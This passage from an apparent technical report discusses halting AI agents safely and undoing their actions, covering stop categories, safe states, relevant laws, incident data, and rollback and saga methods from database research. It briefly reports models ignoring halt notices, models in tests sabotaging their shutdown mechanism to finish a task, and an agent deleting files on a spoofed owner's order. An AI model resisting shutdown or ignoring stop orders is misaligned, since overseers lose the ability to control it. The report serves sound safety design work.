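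Munirathinam also tried a cut-off in the harness, a few lines of code that scan each tool result for the notice and end the loop when they find it. It stopped the agent in 120 of 120 trials across six models and never triggered in 60 trials without a notice. When the same six models only received the notice, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The cut-off's perfect score follows from its design, since ending the loop leaves the model no further turn in which to call a tool. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment could not test whether a real command already in progress would keep running after the cut-off, as happened in Joshi's trials.

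Most of these models are well out of date as of December 2026. The newest, Claude Sonnet 5, was among the five that stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials when they received only the notice. That is a poor result for a fairly recent model, but it comes from one simulated task, and it would be rash to apply it to today's leading models.

Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. In controlled tests, however, some models have sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut them down in order to finish a task. A stop mechanism that works outside the model and checks who gave the order does not depend on the model's judgement in either case.

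### When halting does harm

Engineers learned from machinery that the most abrupt stop isn't always the best. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest under control and leaves the power on. Cutting the power immediately may be fine for a small conveyor belt, but a robot arm holding a heavy part may need power to slow down safely, and perhaps also to keep hold of the part afterwards.

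An agent can have rough equivalents of these categories. For category 0, somebody kills its program and revokes its keys. For category 1, the harness starts nothing new, lets the current step finish or undoes it, and then ends the program. For category 2, the harness starts nothing new but keeps the agent's conversation, connections and access, so a person can ask the agent what it was doing and perhaps let it continue.

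In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can be the most dangerous option. A reactor holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Perez explains that engineers therefore fix the order of a shutdown in advance. If the operators don't respond to an alarm, sensors trigger an automatic shutdown that brings the plant to a defined state, with relief valves and physical containment as backups. Engineers commonly design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards safety.

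A similar arrangement for an agent would be access that expires every few minutes unless the harness renews it. If the harness crashes or somebody cuts its connection, the access lapses on its own. The designer would still have to prevent it from lapsing during an action that needs to finish.

A database migration is a good example of such work. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in ten equal batches, and it copies each batch before deleting the originals. If it halts after six batches, each database holds only some of the records, and a website that reads from just one database won't be able to serve customers whose records are in the other. If it halts between copying and deleting a batch, 1,000 records are in both databases. A change of address may then be saved to only one copy, and later nobody will know which is right.

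A transfer of 500 euros takes the money from one account and then adds it to another. If both accounts are in the same database, the database can treat the two steps as one unit and discard both after an interruption, so even an abrupt halt is harmless. If two companies hold the accounts, a halt between the steps leaves the 500 euros missing until somebody completes the transfer or pays the money back.

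A gentle stop lengthens the halting time. If each batch of the migration takes 20 seconds, a stop that waits for the end of the batch takes 10 seconds on average and 20 at most. That delay is acceptable when the mistake is elsewhere, such as in the letters a helper is drafting. When the running step is the mistake, waiting adds to the loss. The script that deleted 48,000 files in September removed about 468 per second, so waiting 10 seconds to stop it would have deleted about 4,700 more. Smaller batches shorten the wait. With 100 records per batch, the agent would reach a clean stopping point every 2 seconds.

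The person who presses the button may not know which kind of stop the situation needs. The harness could immediately block all new calls and kill whatever is running, except for steps that a developer has marked in advance as must-finish. A second button could kill those too. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt notices instead lets the agent complete "the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". This relies on the model to judge which step that is, just after someone has decided to stop trusting it.

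### What counts as a safe state

Developers need checkable conditions to apply the earlier definition of a safe state as one in which people can leave a halted task without further harm. A first attempt could be that nothing the agent started is still running or waiting to run, and that the data other people rely on are complete and consistent.

The migration shows that this requirement for a safe state is too weak. Suppose the agent opened the company's firewall to let the two databases communicate, and switched off the nightly backup while it worked. It then halts cleanly between two batches, with the website still reading from an untouched copy of the old database. Nothing is running and the data are in order, but the firewall is still open and the nightly backup is still off. A safe state therefore also requires that the agent or someone else has reversed every temporary change.

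A state that is safe when an agent stops may not stay safe. If the agent in the Lisbon example from the first section halts after reserving the car for the wrong month, the trip is in a safe state that evening because the rental company will still cancel free of charge. But if free cancellation ends at noon the next day, that state is no longer safe for a person who comes back after the weekend. A developer has to ask how long the task can stay as it is and whether anyone will look at it by then.

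Sometimes halting an agent cannot produce a safe state. Even if the agent that deleted the PocketOS database in April had stopped immediately afterward, rental customers would still have arrived to find no booking. Perez gives a larger, hypothetical example in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity takes several days to return. Halting an agent that does something people continuously need, such as passing on urgent repair requests, is safe only if somebody else takes over.

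So a developer has to work out the safe state for each task beforehand, much as engineers do for an industrial plant. After a halt, somebody also has to check the databases and the scheduler directly to see whether the task has reached that state. Joshi's trials showed that the harness's message is weak evidence of this, and the agent's account may only repeat that message.

### What the law requires

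Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state. High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, so the rule would not normally cover an agent that sorts a private inbox.

As Perez reads the Act, the provider has to build this capability, and the company that uses the system has to assign people to oversee it. The company must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. But the Act does not say who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Public authorities can force a product off the market but have no power over the stop button. The lack of a definition of a safe state is a serious gap for agents, because whether an agent has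 reached one depends on which of the six sites somebody halted and what they preserved.

Rules elsewhere are even more limited. Perez examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation, and the others mostly suspend a service or its use. One of the three is the EU Act. Another is a Korean law that lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The third is Vietnam's 2025 law, which Perez considers the most complete national one. It requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order a suspension themselves. None of the 40 documents specifies the order in which a system's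 parts should be shut down.

Some American proposals go further. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to cut off access to a model and shut it down, and to preserve the model and its operating data when they do.

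Process plants also offer a precedent for dividing authority between people who see a danger and people trained to deal with it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The incident study in which Perez found no stop in about 80% of cases draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. Each answered a fixed set of questions about every incident without seeing the other's answers. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, and settled the disagreements under rules written in advance. A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm, so a shopping mall's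 withdrawal of its security robots days after one had collided with a small child counted as no stop.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were company decisions, such as withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops were technical cut-offs inside the system, which is what most people imagine as a kill switch.

Perez judged that people had an unused means of stopping the system in 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, and that some necessary power or technology was missing in the other 632. This split is less secure than the count of cases without a stop, because the two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and changed the answer in five.

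Systems that acted with little supervision over many steps were stopped in 32% of 120 incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no such autonomy. But the autonomous group includes self-driving cars and robots. In 30 of its incidents, the technical means to stop the system was missing. Fifteen of those involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents.

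## What it means for a digital action to be reversible

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so how much of the loss lasts depends on whether people can reverse those effects. Rollback and compensation do not cover every case, because some actions do not need to be undone and others cannot be.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers what happens when a person changes their mind while an agent is working, a milder problem than an agent that goes wrong. Suppose a company asks for an indoor dinner, then decides on an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out the proposal. The agent can easily drop the old plan from its own context, so the difficulty lies in what it has already done to the world. The paper sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world and works out what burden each class imposes when a new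 instruction conflicts with it.

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The action leaves the world as it was | Reading a file | None |
| Exactly reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it | The cost of the second action, usually small |
| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state, but a later action leads to an acceptable one | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | The cost of the compensation, which no method can avoid |
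| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data | Nobody can fully carry out the new instruction |

The last column gives their irreversibility cost principle. If the principle is right, a more capable model can't lower these costs once the proposal has gone out. Only changing the tools or the order of work can lower them, for example by adding a cancellation function to a booking service or having the agent leave its payments until last.

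They also define a reversibility ratio for each task:

ρ = (no-change tools + exactly reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

An agent with four search tools, two drafting tools and two booking tools has a ratio of 6/8, or 0.75. Zhai and colleagues expect tasks with a lower ratio to be harder to change halfway through.

### How far back to go

Zhai and colleagues propose the earliest-conflict rollback rule for deciding how much of its work an agent should keep when a new instruction arrives. The agent checks its past actions in order until it finds a compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instruction. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything it has done since that point, and plans the rest again. In the dinner example, it keeps its guest list and sends a correction to the proposal.

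The best point to return to is just before the conflicting action. A later point would leave that action in place, while an earlier one would discard more work and require at least as much compensation.

However, the proof only compares points on a single timeline, and the rule undoes everything after the chosen point. Suppose the Lisbon agent had booked the wrong flight and then the right hotel. The rule would cancel both and pay the hotel's fee, when replacing only the flight would be cheaper. The rule works better for the actual mistake, the June car, because the flight and hotel were booked before it. The rule also leaves in place conflicting actions that are exactly reversible. For example, a draft budget for an indoor dinner, written before the proposal, remains until the agent notices it is out of date.

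Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a benchmark they built from three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each job has 12 to 15 steps. In the first eight, the agent only searches or drafts. The ninth is a compensable action, such as sending the proposal. Immediately after its first compensable or irreversible action, the agent receives a new instruction that contradicts that action. A language model grades the outcome from 1 to 5. The main experiment compared seven methods over 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. Five of the methods appear below.

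| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Completed steps thrown away | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Compensate everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undo nothing and continue with the new instruction | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

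The rule discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, with no statistically significant difference in quality. But the timing of the instruction favoured the rule. The instruction always came right after the action it contradicted, so the rule had at most about one step to discard, while a restart also discarded eight good ones. In separate runs with a scripted stand-in for the model, Zhai and colleagues delayed the instruction until the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions. The rule then discarded 2.10 steps and the restart 7.67, a ratio of less than four.

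The rule didn't save computing either, since it used about 17% more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than the restart. Its more useful advantage may be that it needed fewer actions to undo or compensate for earlier ones, with 0.78 per run against 3.44 for the restart. In a real job, many of those actions would involve paying cancellation fees or emailing corrections to people who had already received an unnecessary message.

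Going back also helps little if the model then plans badly. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the instruction (2.08) and worse than starting again (2.48). Current models probably replan much better, so the quality scores are likely out of date. The number of wasted steps depends mainly on the rule and barely changed from model to model.

Quality fell with the reversibility ratio, from 3.70 when every tool was harmless or exactly reversible to 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. But quality also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, in runs where the agent knew the instruction from the start and had nothing to undo. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from the tasks being harder in general.

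### Problems with the four classes

Zhai and colleagues call their no-change class "idempotent" and define it in words as actions that do not modify the world. Their formula, however, requires only that performing the action twice have the same effect as performing it once. Deleting a storage volume meets that requirement, so under the formula, the request that destroyed the PocketOS database would need no undo. The definition in words is the one to use. Idempotence in the formula's sense is still useful because an agent can safely repeat an idempotent call when it doesn't know whether the first attempt went through.

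Even reading data can do harm. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify 536 tools that agents use and warn that a database query can begin with the command for reading and still call a function that changes data. They also treat fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data, because the request can carry information out.

The cost principle is true mostly because of how the classes are defined. Zhai and colleagues prove that a compensable action has an unavoidable cost by noting that compensation has a cost by definition. No experiment could have contradicted this, and StreamBench didn't test it. The difficulty is in deciding which class an action belongs to. The June car booking is compensable, but if the rental company cancels it for free, the only unavoidable cost is a minute of somebody's time. The irreversible class also includes actions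 for which compensation is "impossible" only in the sense that nobody is willing to bear its cost.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which presents an undo system for agents that work across several applications, classifies a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible, as Mohammadi and colleagues did with the email in their trip example. They disagree about whether an undo only has to produce an acceptable situation or has to restore one in which the recipient never learned the contents.

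The reversibility ratio has a plainer fault. It counts tools but ignores how often the agent uses them. An agent with nine search tools and one payment tool scores 0.9 even if half of its calls are payments. Zhai and colleagues derive from the ratio that a run of *n* steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. That holds only if the agent uses the tools with such costs at least in proportion to their share of the toolbox.

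A count of tools can understate or overstate the effects of agents' actions. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools for agents and found that tools which modify something made up 36.0% of the total but 64.8% of downloads. Downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool, but they suggest that a count of tools understates how much agents change. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels put 21.5% of their tools in the irreversible class, while Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. These two figures rest on different samples and definitions, so the gap between them is only a rough indication that a count of tools overstates how often agents act irreversibly.

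The ratio also doesn't account for the order of the steps. A change of mind during the first eight steps of a StreamBench job requires no compensation, regardless of which tools the agent might have used later.

### An undo that might work and an undo that must

Researchers in automated planning, the study of how programs choose sequences of actions, have long asked when an action is reversible. Under the basic definition, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the earlier state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) also defines a stricter property, uniform reversibility, which requires the same sequence to work from every starting state under consideration.

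Setting a flag, a standard example of a reversible action, does not always meet that stricter definition. Zhai and colleagues list it as exactly reversible because a program can unset the flag. But if the flag was already on, setting it changes nothing, and unsetting it afterwards turns off something that somebody had wanted on. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) states more generally that if an action overwrites a value without checking it first, no single undo procedure is guaranteed to work from every starting state. An agent can get around this by recording the old value first, so it knows which state to restore.

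An action and the attempts to undo it can each have several possible outcomes. Med and colleagues allowed for this in 2024 by distinguishing weak from strong reversal, and Canonaco and colleagues added a limit on the resources a reversal can use.

- An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its possible outcomes, at least one possible course of events leads back to the earlier state.
- It is strongly reversible if some plan leads back whatever happens, on the assumption that an attempt which can succeed will not fail forever.
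- It is reversible within a budget *k* if the way back costs at most *k*. For weak reversal, this means the cheapest successful route from each outcome. For strong reversal, it means the most expensive course the plan could take.

In one example, an agent shops online by searching for a suitable item, adding it to the cart and placing the order. The penalty is 10 for returning an item that has already shipped and 1 for every other action. Adding an item can fail because it has just sold out, and the agent then has to search again.

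Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1. If the item is in the cart, the agent removes it, which uses 1 unit of the budget. If the item sold out, the agent searches for another candidate, which also uses 1 unit. Either way, the agent again has a candidate and an empty cart.

Undoing an order means getting back to the point where the item was in the cart:

- not yet shipped: cancel, search, add = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
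- already shipped: return, search, add = 10 + 1 + 1 = 12

The agent can't choose which of these happens, so no budget below 12 makes the order even weakly reversible. A budget of 12 is enough only if adding the item works at the first attempt. Each failure adds another search and another attempt, so after *n* failures the total is 12 + 2*n*. This total has no upper limit, so the order is not strongly reversible within any budget, even though the agent will eventually succeed if the shop keeps restocking. If the shop has discontinued the item, the agent can never return to the earlier state.

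The cost of undoing an action can be unlimited in the worst case but modest on average. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages, because their model has no probabilities. But if adding the item failed half the time, undoing a shipped order would cost 14 on average.

The example also depends on a rather strict definition of what must be restored. Most shoppers who regret an order want their money back and don't care whether the item is in the cart again. For them the undo costs 1 before shipping and 10 afterwards, and the loop disappears. An agent's designer should therefore decide which parts of the earlier state matter before estimating the cost of restoring them.

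The distinction between weak and strong reversal also applies to real accidents. PocketOS recovered its deleted database, so the deletion was reversible in the weak sense, but it was not reversible in the strong sense because nobody could have promised the recovery beforehand.

Canonaco and colleagues applied their method to 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems and found a possible way to undo 900 of them. They could guarantee a return to the earlier state at a limited cost for 383 actions, and only with no limit on the cost for another 506. All but two of those 506 came from a single problem about air travel, so the proportion is weak evidence about actions in general. Med and colleagues had classed those 504 air travel actions as strongly reversible, along with actions that can be undone at a limited cost, because they tested only whether a return was guaranteed. Canonaco and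 colleagues' method searches a restricted set of undo plans, so a plan with a limited cost may still exist for some of the 504.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the reversibility of an action between 0 and 1. An exact undo can score 1, compensation scores lower the more it leaves unrecovered, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. If the Lisbon flight is fully refundable, the hotel keeps a fifth of the price and nobody can recall the email, the scores might be 1, 0.8 and 0, so the whole trip scores 0. This is useful as a warning that something in the sequence can't be undone, but a budget is more useful for measuring loss, because a harmless email and an unrecoverable payment of a million euros would both score 0.

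### What reversibility depends on

Each of these schemes assigns a class or a score to an action, but the same command can be easy to undo one day and impossible to undo the next. Reversibility seems to depend on how much time has passed, how much effort or money the undo takes, who has the means to undo the action, and who has already seen its effect or relied on it.

Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration cover much of what makes a digital action reversible. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or the person it works for, must be able to write that state back without asking anyone else. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working across sessions, explains that the second condition often fails because payments and messages frequently have no literal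 undo, since the agent does not own them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that people should judge an undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on one computer does not retract a software release that contained it.

Four cases put these circumstances to the test.

If the owner of a deleted file has a complete, current copy, they can restore it in minutes with little effort. Without a copy, the same command is irreversible. If the latest backup is from last night, the owner can recover last night's version but loses today's work.

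Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, simulated a colleague editing a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Putting back the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits touched the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In another test, a tool created a database table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, which is a perfect undo by the strict definition, but it also destroyed the other person's data. Time therefore matters even when a perfect copy exists, because other people keep working.

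Deleting a backup removes the means of undoing other actions, even though the original file is still there and everyone can use it. The owner can make a new backup at any time, but older versions that only the deleted backup contained are gone.

Suppose an agent plans to delete a file and its backup. Either deletion alone is recoverable, because the other copy remains, but the two together are irreversible. Rating the plan by its least reversible step therefore gives the wrong answer unless the second deletion is assessed as if the first had already happened. Something similar happened in September to a developer who lost 48,218 files to a script that also damaged the Git history that might have restored them.

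When a password leaks, the disclosure is permanent because nobody can make a stranger forget it. But the owner can make the leaked password useless by changing it, and needs nobody's cooperation because they control the system that accepts it. How much this helps depends heavily on time, since a stranger who logs in first may copy data or create a second account, and changing the password reverses neither.

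Waghmare and Sufi's scheme rates disclosure as irreversible and doesn't allow anyone to lower the rating while the action remains a disclosure. That is a sensible precaution when an agent is about to send something, but it is too coarse for deciding what to do afterwards. If an agent discloses a password, for example, a quick response can prevent nearly all of the harm.

When a medical record leaks, the patient can't change the diagnosis as they could a leaked password. A backup doesn't help because the hospital still has the original. Limiting the damage depends on the people who received the copy. The hospital can ask them to delete it but can't check that they did. If an employer has already rejected the patient because of the diagnosis, deleting the copy comes too late to prevent that harm. Stein mentions an accident of this kind, in which an agent's mistake exposed hundreds of thousands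 of patient records.

Even here, somebody may have a short time to prevent the harm. If an agent puts the record behind a public link and the hospital closes the link before anyone opens it, the record has not been disclosed. The same command would have led to a disclosure if someone had opened the link first.

### The undo window and the reversibility margin

The undo window, *W*, is the period during which people can still cancel an action, roll it back or compensate for it with an acceptable amount of effort or money. It closes as soon as a deadline passes, the last usable copy disappears, undoing the action would take too much effort or money, or somebody sees the effect or relies on it.

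The window therefore depends on the budget. Suppose an order like the one in the shopping example ships after two hours, and the shop accepts returns for 14 days. With a budget of 5, the window is two hours, because a return would exceed the budget. With a budget of 15, it is 14 days, provided the agent doesn't have to search too many times. A buyer who discovers the mistake the next morning can undo the order only with the larger budget.

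A window is only useful if people can act within it. The reversibility margin, *M*, is the time left over:

M = W − (notice time + decision time + undo time)

Like the formula for stopping distance, this one is original to this report. It combines the reaction times used in engineering with the database idea of a commit. All times count from the wrong action. A positive margin means that the undo finishes before the window closes.

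Suppose an agent sends money to the wrong account, and the bank holds the transfer for 30 minutes before releasing it. A person notices after 20 minutes, takes 5 to decide and cancels in 1:

M = 30 − (20 + 5 + 1) = 4 minutes

If the bank sends the money instantly and offers no recall, the window is zero:

M = 0 − (20 + 5 + 1) = −26 minutes

In the second case, even a much faster reaction would not get the money back. If the person noticed after one minute, decided at once and took another minute to cancel, the margin would still be minus 2 minutes. With the 30-minute hold, the same reaction would leave 28 minutes to spare.

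The formula leaves out halting time because stopping the agent doesn't affect a transfer the bank has already received. This makes the margin useful alongside stopping distance. An agent that nobody can halt quickly may do little lasting harm if all its actions have wide margins, but a single instant transfer can cause a permanent loss even if the agent halts immediately afterward. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the agent's request, PocketOS would have had a margin of nearly two days, because Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes.

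Undoing can also take longer when there are more wrong actions. Suppose the agent makes 50 wrong transfers within a few seconds, and the person has to cancel them one at a time, at a minute each. Cancelling starts after 25 minutes, so the person can stop five before the bank releases the other 45 at 30 minutes. The margin for the first transfer is still 4 minutes, but for the tenth it is minus 5. A button that cancelled the whole batch in one minute would stop all 50. A designer who tests the undo on a single action can easily miss that it is too slow for a batch.

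An average margin can also be misleading. The margin in the example is 4 minutes only if somebody always notices after 20. If the time to notice is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 minutes, the average is still 20, but the person saves the money only if they notice within 24 minutes, which happens 60% of the time. Lengthening the hold from 30 minutes to 40 would raise this to 85%.

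## Rollback, compensation and output that cannot be recalled

Database programmers originally needed a way to undo changes because computers crashed in the middle of a job. They first solved this by keeping every change provisional until the whole job was complete. Later solutions dealt with work for which that was impossible or impractical.

### The transaction and its log

A transaction is a group of actions that a database treats as a single unit. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) compares it to a contract, which binds either all the parties or none. A transaction obeys the rules for the data, takes effect entirely or not at all, and survives failures once it commits.

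Take the transfer of 500 euros that an abrupt halt could leave half done, and suppose that account A holds 800 euros and account B holds 200. To be able to finish or discard the whole transfer after a power failure, the database writes each change in a log before it touches the accounts:

- transfer 17, account A, old value 800, new value 300
- transfer 17, account B, old value 200, new value 700
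- transfer 17, commit

When the database restarts, it looks for the commit record. If the record is missing, the database restores the old values. If the record is there, the database writes the new values again in case they never reached the disk. The database has to record the old balance before writing the new one, because a crash could otherwise leave the new balance on the disk and no record of the old one.

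The power may also fail during the undo, so an undo has to be safe to repeat. Setting account A back to 800 twice does no harm, but adding 500 to it twice would leave the balance 500 too high. Gray describes a remedy in which each piece of data carries a version number, so the database can check whether it has already undone a change.

The log also has to survive whatever damages the data. Gray recommends keeping it on several devices that fail independently.

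Two-phase commit, which Gray likens to a wedding, lets a transaction span several databases. A coordinator first asks each database whether it is ready to commit. Any database can refuse, but one that has agreed must wait for the coordinator's decision. If all agree, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise, they all abort.

In principle, this could allow the whole Lisbon trip from the first section to be undone with a single rollback. But the airline, the hotel and the rental company would each have to keep their part of the booking locked until the customer's agent announced the outcome, and if the agent crashed before then, they might wait for hours. Few companies would let a stranger's software lock up their stock this way.

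### Actions that a log cannot undo

Restoring an old value works only for things that the database controls. Gray therefore separated protected actions, which the system can and must undo if a transaction aborts, from real actions, which nobody can undo. The examples of real actions are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray added drilling a hole in a piece of metal. (There are also unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, which nobody needs to undo.)

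A system can handle real actions by postponing them until the transaction commits. Suppose a customer asks a cash machine for 100 euros. The database reduces the balance and writes "pay out 100 euros, number 8841" in its log, but the machine does not pay yet. If the balance is too low or the connection fails, the transaction aborts and no money has left the machine. After the commit, the system reads the postponed action from the log and carries it out. If it crashes before doing so, it finds the entry when it restarts. The number allows it to discard duplicates.

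This is an early form of staging, which means holding an effect back so that it can still be dropped before commit. It has two weaknesses. If the machine loses power as the notes come out, the log may not show whether the customer has the money, unless the dispenser keeps its own count. If the machine turns out to be empty, the bank has to credit the money back to the account, because the transaction has already committed. Staging therefore works best for actions that are almost certain to succeed.

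### Long tasks and the saga

Rollback also requires that no other transaction uses the provisional data. If a second transaction spends the 500 euros in account B and the transfer then aborts, the database would also have to undo the second transaction, which may already have committed. Databases usually prevent this with locks, which make other transactions wait.

Waiting is tolerable if transactions are short. According to Gray, the largest airlines and banks in 1981 had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 active transactions at any instant, each lasting a second or two. A travel booking, by contrast, can stay open for days. Long transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked, until the database aborts one of them. Gray reports that deadlock frequency appears to rise with the square of the number of simultaneous transactions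 and the fourth power of their size. If so, going from 100 active transactions to 10,000 would make deadlocks 10,000 times as frequent. If each transaction also touched ten times as many records, deadlocks would be 100 million times as frequent.

An agent makes this worse because it may wait a minute for the model between two tool calls, and the locks would stay in place all that time.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each step commits separately and releases its locks, so other transactions can run between steps, but the developer has to supply a compensating transaction for each step. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

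Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, state the guarantee exactly. With *T* for a step and *C* for its compensation, a saga of *n* steps that run one after another can end in two ways:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₁  (where *k* is at least 1 and less than *n*)

The Lisbon trip has five steps: the flight, the hotel, the car, the payment and the email. Suppose the rental company has no cars left. Step three fails inside the rental company's own database, which rolls it back, so there is nothing to compensate there. Two steps have committed, so *k* is 2 and the history is:

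book flight, book hotel, cancel hotel, cancel flight

The car for the wrong month is a different kind of failure. The rental company accepted that booking, so step three committed and a saga would simply have gone on to the payment. If a person notices the wrong month before the payment and aborts the saga, *k* is 3:

book flight, book hotel, book car, cancel car, cancel hotel, cancel flight

The saga cannot be undone automatically after the email is sent. In this model, the last step has no compensation because its commit completes the saga.

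The reverse order matters when one step relies on an earlier one. Suppose the agent had opened a customer account with the rental company and then used that account to book the car. If the agent closed the account first, it might be unable to cancel the booking.

A designer can avoid cancelling everything by adding a save point, a recorded stage that the task returns to instead of the beginning. With a save point after the hotel booking, the agent could try a second rental company before cancelling the flight and the room.

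In the formal model, every compensation is certain to commit once the saga aborts. In practice, a hotel's website may be down, so the software has to retry the cancellation without producing a second refund. Gray anticipated much of this in 1981, using a travel agency as the example. Each step returns the name of its compensating transaction and the inputs it needs, such as a booking reference. The system stores these in a log that people can read, so the cancellation is ready before anyone needs it. If nothing else works, the compensating transaction can send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

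### What compensation leaves behind

Between a step and its compensation, the step's effect is real and other people can see it. Suppose a hotel charges 120 euros a night while it has at least five free rooms and 150 when it has fewer. If an agent books a room, another guest books one, and the agent then cancels, the other guest may have paid the higher price because of the agent's booking.

| Event | If the agent books and cancels | If the agent never books |
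|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 rooms free at 120 euros | 5 rooms free at 120 euros |
| The agent books | 4 rooms free at 150 euros | |
| The other guest books | 3 rooms free, guest owes 150 euros | 4 rooms free, guest owes 120 euros |
| The agent cancels | 4 rooms free | |
| At the end | 4 rooms free at 150 euros | 4 rooms free at 150 euros |

After the cancellation, the hotel has the same number of free rooms at the same price as if the booking had never been made. But the other guest pays 30 euros more because of the cancelled booking. Someone who checked only the room count would think the cancellation had undone everything.

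To remove this trace as well, the hotel would have to undo the guest's booking, then anything someone did because of it, and so on. Database researchers call this a cascading abort. Gray describes an early proposal to record which transactions depended on which, so that a correction could spread to all of them. Graham Wood, a researcher at Newcastle, showed that the record of dependencies would grow exponentially.

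*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes how a compensation can undo a transaction without undoing the others that the original transaction affected. Its model covers several kinds of correct compensation, from ordinary undo to procedures written for one application.

The hotel example has something of both. Adding and subtracting rooms give the same total in any order, so the cancellation restores the room count exactly even though another guest booked in between. The price depends on when the hotel reads the count, so later changes to the count cannot correct it. The hotel could refund the guest 30 euros, but somebody would have to write that business decision into the compensation.

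How fully a compensation repairs an action depends on what other people did before it ran, which the developer can't know when writing the compensation code. For example, if an agent lists a 900-euro laptop at 90 euros for ten minutes, restoring the price takes one command, but the shop still has to deal with every customer who ordered in those ten minutes. A shorter interval leaves less to repair, though other companies' software may place orders within seconds.

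There is also no general test for whether a compensation is good enough. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* finds many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory. A developer who reads that a tool "supports compensation" still has to find out what the compensation restores and for whom.

### Why irreversible steps go last

Some steps have no acceptable compensation, so a saga that includes them must run its steps in a suitable order. Later database research classifies steps by whether they can be compensated and whether retrying them guarantees success. A compensatable step has a compensation, such as cancelling a hotel booking. A retriable step may fail at first but will succeed if the software repeats it enough times. A pivot is neither, so it may fail permanently, and it cannot be compensated once it succeeds.

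The safe order is all the compensatable steps, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If a step fails for good after an irreversible step has taken effect, the task can neither finish nor be undone. So every step after the first irreversible one must be certain to succeed eventually.

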